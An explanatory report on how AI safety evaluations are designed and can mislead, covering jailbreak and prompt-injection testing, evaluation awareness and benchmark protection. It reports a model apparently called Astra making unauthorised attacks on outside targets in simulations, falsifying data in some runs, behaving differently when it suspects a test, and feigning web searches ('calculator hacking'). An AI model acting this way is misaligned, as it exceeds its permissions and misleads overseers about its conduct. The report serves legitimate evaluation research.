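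The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. AISI later reported that Astra carried out such unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

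OpenAI's test therefore showed a great improvement in a behaviour that got worse in AISI's test. The difference might come from Astra's greater ability to attack, the temptation on offer or the simulation, in which other language models made up every tool's responses. Whatever the cause, a result of zero on the honeypot test doesn't show that Astra stays within its permissions in general.

### Fixed lists of attacks and attackers who adapt

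Testing against a fixed list of attacks tends to overstate the strength of a defence, because a real attacker who fails can try something else. The list contains attacks that worked against earlier models, and the developer can keep training until those attacks fail. An adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the new defence.

OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for Astra has this weakness because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models. That also explains why GPT-5.6 Sol refused so few of them. Half the prompts came from an attacker held out of training. OpenAI published only the combined scores, but we can use them to calculate a minimum for the held-out half. If Astra refused 97.3% of all the prompts in a category, it refused at least 94.6% of the held-out half, even if it refused every prompt in the other half.

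| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused | GPT-6 Astra, refused | Astra's minimum on held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Astra had clearly learned more than the style of the training attackers. But the table can't show how Astra would handle an attacker who studied its replies, because nobody wrote these prompts in response to Astra.

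OpenAI had recognised this limitation by March 2026, when it replaced its jailbreak benchmark before releasing GPT-5.4. In the new test, the attacker can change its approach during a conversation. For Astra, OpenAI used attackers that were quite different from those in training and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt within a set limit. Astra also did better than earlier models against these attackers, which is stronger evidence that its mitigations work outside the test set than its results on the fixed list.

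In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection through outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attack on Astra independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

The security company Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on 1,810 attacks collected from its own competitions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement therefore held on attacks from another source, but the rate is well above the 3% suggested by OpenAI's internal test. Gray Swan's attacks are also a fixed list, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

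Testing with an adaptive attacker can also overstate a model's robustness if the model was trained against that attacker. OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used a version of it to test dots, agents powered by Astra that work for long periods and read new emails as they arrive. GPT-Red refined its emails using the agent's responses, but none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then changed the agents' instructions, which reduced the problems when it retested selected scenarios. This shows only that the changes helped in the cases that prompted them, and OpenAI says it is still addressing other known vulnerabilities.

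A fixed list is still useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes both regression tests of Astra on previously discovered jailbreaks and new rounds of attacks by OpenAI's latest automated attackers.

### When a model recognises the test

A mitigation may also appear to work because of what researchers call evaluation awareness, where the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in normal use, even if every test item is new. OpenAI likens tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to tests whose items have leaked into training.

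Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI did this in a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept the earlier part of each task and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, with a language model imitating the responses of tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paired difference is at least 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

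But Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. OpenAI gives several reasons to trust the comparison anyway:

- When it kept only tasks in which neither model expressed such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.
- When another model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would reach 50%.
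- Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring almost equally often in the simulation and in real use.

The first check rules out the simplest explanation, that openly expressed suspicion caused the whole improvement, but it can't rule out suspicion that the model doesn't write down. This is a more serious concern for Astra than for earlier models, because OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour. The second check measures how realistic the simulation looks to another model, which may miss clues that Astra would notice.

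Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own tests of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Given those rates and only three days of testing, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

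Anthropic has the same difficulty with its simulated audits. For its main case studies, it selected runs in which the model didn't say it was in a test, but it cautions that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong forum commentary, is more critical of OpenAI and suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign rather than good news.

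Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. When OpenAI published the card, AISI was running further experiments to measure how much such beliefs affected Astra's behaviour.

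## How can a test set be protected, and when should it be replaced?

An evaluator can protect a test set by hiding its items, limiting how many scores are released, or replacing the set before it stops being a reliable measure. Each safeguard works against only some threats, and most make the results harder for outsiders to check.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and final sets | Tuning on the items that decide the reported score | Twice as many items to write |
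| Limited submissions | Learning hidden answers from scores | Little help in finding faults |
| Private items | Training on the test, by accident or design | Outsiders can't inspect the items or repeat the test |
| Public set with a private twin | Undetected training on the public items | Fewer items in each half |
| Regular renewal | A build-up of leakage and tuning | Scores from different editions don't match |
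| Generated items | Memorising particular items | Items resemble one another, so each carries less information |

None of these protections keeps a test difficult. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly than public ones, though they had only four private benchmarks to study.

### Practice tests and official tests

AILuminate tests whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous prompts. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its first version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard and grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Its publisher, the industry association MLCommons, had suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as the test needed. It then divided them into 12,000 for practice and 12,000 that it keeps private, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. A developer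 can go through three stages:

1. The offline practice test uses the practice prompts and an open-source grader, and developers can run it repeatedly while they train a model.
2. The online practice test uses the private grader and about half of the full prompt set, chosen at random. Developers can use the results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name.
3. In the official test, MLCommons runs the complete secret set with the private grader.

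The second stage may be a weak point. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the online sample as a random subset of "the full benchmark prompt set". If that means the secret prompts, a developer who practises repeatedly could tune against half the items that decide the official grade. Limiting attempts would reduce this risk.

### ARC Prize's semi-private set

Testing a commercial model usually means sending every item to the company's servers, so the ARC Prize Foundation keeps two hidden sets of its visual puzzles. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set and uses the private set to decide its annual contest. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, each set contains 120 tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Contest entries run without internet access, which protects the private tasks well but excludes the commercial models that most people want to compare.

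ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, its testing policy, sets these rules for the semi-private set:

- Companies must agree not to retain any of the data.
- The foundation turns off web search, which could leak tasks to the web.
- It reports a single run, which may cost no more than $10,000.
- Companies can't expect repeated tests to help them improve a model.
- A new version of the benchmark comes out roughly once a year.

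Unlike the Ladder, which limits what each score reveals, these rules limit how many scores a company gets. A single run saves money and exposes the tasks less, but its score is more affected by chance.

The foundation also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. ARC Prize Foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports an early check in which the program that won the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. A newer entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. The public tasks in that version are somewhat easier, so the foundation now accepts a gap of up to 10 points when it verifies a community entry, a limit the 2020 program would exceed.

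The permitted gap for ARC-AGI-2 is only three points, which seems too strict. A score of 50% on 120 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points from chance alone, so the rule could reject many honest entries. The rule works better for very weak systems, since a score of 5% has a standard error of two points.

The foundation also watches for a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores over time, which may mean that models have begun to learn the semi-private tasks too. But the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly every task, so this warning is most useful while scores are well below the maximum.

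### Secrecy and outside checking

A dispute arose over who had seen the private problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's advanced maths benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this access. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that Epoch was keeping a held-out set from the company. Epoch later accepted that it should have been more open with contributors.

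This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that keeps a promise not to train on a test can still choose between versions of a model by their scores on it, and OpenAI had that opportunity when its rivals did not. Outsiders also couldn't examine the problems for signs of memorisation. The held-out set was the right remedy, provided Epoch ran it independently and published the score next to the one on the problems OpenAI had seen.

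In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring procedure) private and making its design public. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this approach on the SAT, the American university entrance test, whose publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

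Publishing a test's design wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, so readers also need to know who paid for a test and who has seen it. Keeping an answer key private also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers in it. OpenZeppelin could dispute four of the flaws listed in EVMbench only because it could examine them.

One compromise is to publish only part of the set. Sculley and colleagues cite FACTS Grounding, which releases half its items and keeps the other half private. Outsiders can inspect the public half and repeat that part of the test. As with GSM8k and its private counterpart, a much lower score on the private half suggests that the model has trained on the public half. A random split makes the halves about equally difficult, but each half gives a less precise score than the whole set would.

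A newer approach hides the items from the developer without giving the evaluator the model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a pilot in which the model is run on the prompts inside a secure computing environment, so neither side can see what the other supplied. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the pilot, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used unreleased MLCommons prompts, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. This could remove the need to trust a company's promise to delete the prompts, but the public still can't check whether the prompts are any good.

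### Renewed and generated items

LiveBench replaces its questions frequently. Sculley and colleagues explain that it takes them from recent material, such as news articles and research papers, and withholds the latest ones. Older questions can then be published for outsiders to check. But the source material is public from the start, so some leakage is still possible, and many subjects don't produce a steady supply of suitable questions.

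In the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest on Kaggle, entrants submit their models, and the organisers freeze them for three months before testing them on software problems collected during that time. This rules out memorisation, but a developer who needs to choose between two safety filters this week can't wait three months for the result.

Replacing a test set makes model versions harder to compare because the questions change as well as the models. Replacing a tenth of the items at a time reduces this problem, since successive editions share most of their items and an evaluator can compare models on those.

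Generating test items from templates takes less work than writing each one by hand. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that 26 used templates. One of these, HolisticBias, has 26 sentence templates, such as "I am an [attribute] who is [attribute]", and fills them with about 600 descriptive terms to produce 459,800 test cases. An evaluator could draw a fresh sample for every test. Memorising earlier samples would then help a model only if it also learned the templates, which is a real danger when there are so few. The test cases also can't be counted as 459,800 independent items, because many of them share a template.

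Language models can also write the items, as they did for 21 of the 102 datasets in the review released since 2023. These items vary more than filled-in templates, but the model may leave out some kinds of requests.

### Simulated conversations

A fixed prompt can't fully test how a model behaves in a long conversation, because the earlier replies are already written. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. They cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and the simulated users are deliberately difficult. The tests can reveal problems that develop over many turns, such as a model encouraging a user to depend on it. GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on all the mental health tests.

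The drawback is that two models may start with the same scenario but face different conversations after their first replies. If one model calms the user immediately, the rest of its test is easier. That is realistic, but the models are no longer answering the same items. The simulated user is also part of the harness, so a developer who improves the simulated user has to rerun the older models.

OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, which can make failures look rarer than they are for users. Suppose a model has 100 conversations with different users, writes 20 messages in each, and gives one dangerous reply in each of ten conversations. It complies in 99.5% of its messages, but one user in ten received a dangerous reply. Counting each scenario as one item and running it several times is a safer way to compare models, because messages in the same conversation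 aren't independent.

### Resampled user traffic

A second addition estimates how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
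3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies and use the failure rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results.

OpenAI used this kind of resampling to calculate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs complied with its harassment policy, which amounts to about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

Resampled conversations are also hard to distinguish from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the resampled ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests.

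The forecasts were most useful for detecting large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Resampling predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. Resampling gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average error was no lower.

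The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the resampling software and the live product.

These estimates are difficult to compare over time because people's requests change with the seasons, the news and the available features. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and its successor, although changes to system prompts may have caused some of the variation. A lower failure rate for a new model could therefore just mean that users were asking easier questions.

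Having both models answer the same sampled conversations solves this problem and allows a paired comparison. But if the developer reuses that sample for future models, it becomes another fixed evaluation set and gradually stops representing current users. Drawing a fresh sample for each release and running both the new and previous models on it gives a fair comparison on current traffic.

A sample of a million conversations will miss most very rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Outsiders also lack access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat conversations instead, their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

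Yu and colleagues suggest that outsiders make a simpler estimate by multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common that kind of request is in WildChat. For Claude 3 Haiku, their formula gives about one failure per 100,000 requests for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (Their table lists 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match the formula.) These figures are rough because benchmark prompts may be much harder than ordinary requests on the same subject.

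### Replacing a worn-out set

Several signs suggest that a set is nearing the end of its useful life:

- The best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart.
- Models can recite items, or do much better on them than on new items of the same kind.
- Reviewers find that many of the remaining failures are mistakes in the items or the grader.
- Developers have used the scores to choose between a large number of versions.

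MLCommons (2026) plans to retire AILuminate prompts based on measurements like these, not on a fixed schedule. It will use item response theory to find prompts that no longer distinguish between systems, and replace them from a reserve. After each change, it will check that the set still covers all 12 hazards at a suitable range of difficulty. Contributors will then write new prompts to fill any gaps.

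A developer should set the conditions for retiring a test before seeing a new model's results. Otherwise, it could drop a test because the model did badly, then claim the test was flawed. Even a sound decision, such as OpenAI's to withdraw two monitoring tests for repair after GPT-5.4 did poorly on them, is easier to trust if the developer set the conditions beforehand.

When a set meets those conditions, the developer should run the old and new sets on the same models for a time, with the same harness. If the grader has changed too, the developer should also rescore the older models' saved answers. Suppose each set has 1,000 items, and the developer tests three existing versions on both sets before releasing a fourth:

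| Version | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 61% |
| 2 | 98% | 72% |
| 3 | 99% | 70% |
| 4 | Not tested | 78% |

On the overlapping items, version 4 scored eight points higher than version 3. Without pairing, that gap has a standard error of about two points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A reader who saw only the headline figures, which fell from 99% to 78%, might wrongly think that safety had declined.

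The developer can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a fixed amount, because the difference is 33 points for version 1, 26 for version 2 and 29 for version 3. It should plot two separate series and show where they overlap. Versions 2 and 3 swap ranks on the new set, but the two-point gap between them there is about one standard error, so the reversal may be due to chance. If the reversal persists with more items, the developer should read the items on which the two versions' results differ.

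Version 4's eight-point lead would be less convincing if the developer had built the new set from version 3's failures.

The developer should publish a record of what changed in the test set, when and why. MLCommons intends to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why it was included. It can publish its rules for making such decisions while keeping the prompts private. After retiring a set, the developer can release it in full so that outsiders can check the old results.

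### What a report should state

Readers can judge a comparison only if the report tells them how the developer made it. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give scores without confidence intervals, and that only 34% state which risks they leave out. A report comparing two models or mitigations should include:

- **Versions:** the exact model and test set, with dates. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* treats a system as a new one after any change that affects how it works from end to end.
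- **Harness:** the prompts, tools, effort setting, budget and number of retries, and whether they were the same for both systems.
- **Grader:** the model or rule that scored the answers, the policy it applied, and how often it agreed with people.
- **Items:** how many there were in total and in each category, where they came from, how many were related, and what the test leaves out.
- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for the difference between the systems, paired if they answered the same items.
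- **Variants tried:** how many versions, settings or mitigations the developer scored on this set before choosing the one in the report.
- **Use in training:** whether the items, close copies or data from the same source went into training or tuning, and who had access to the private items.
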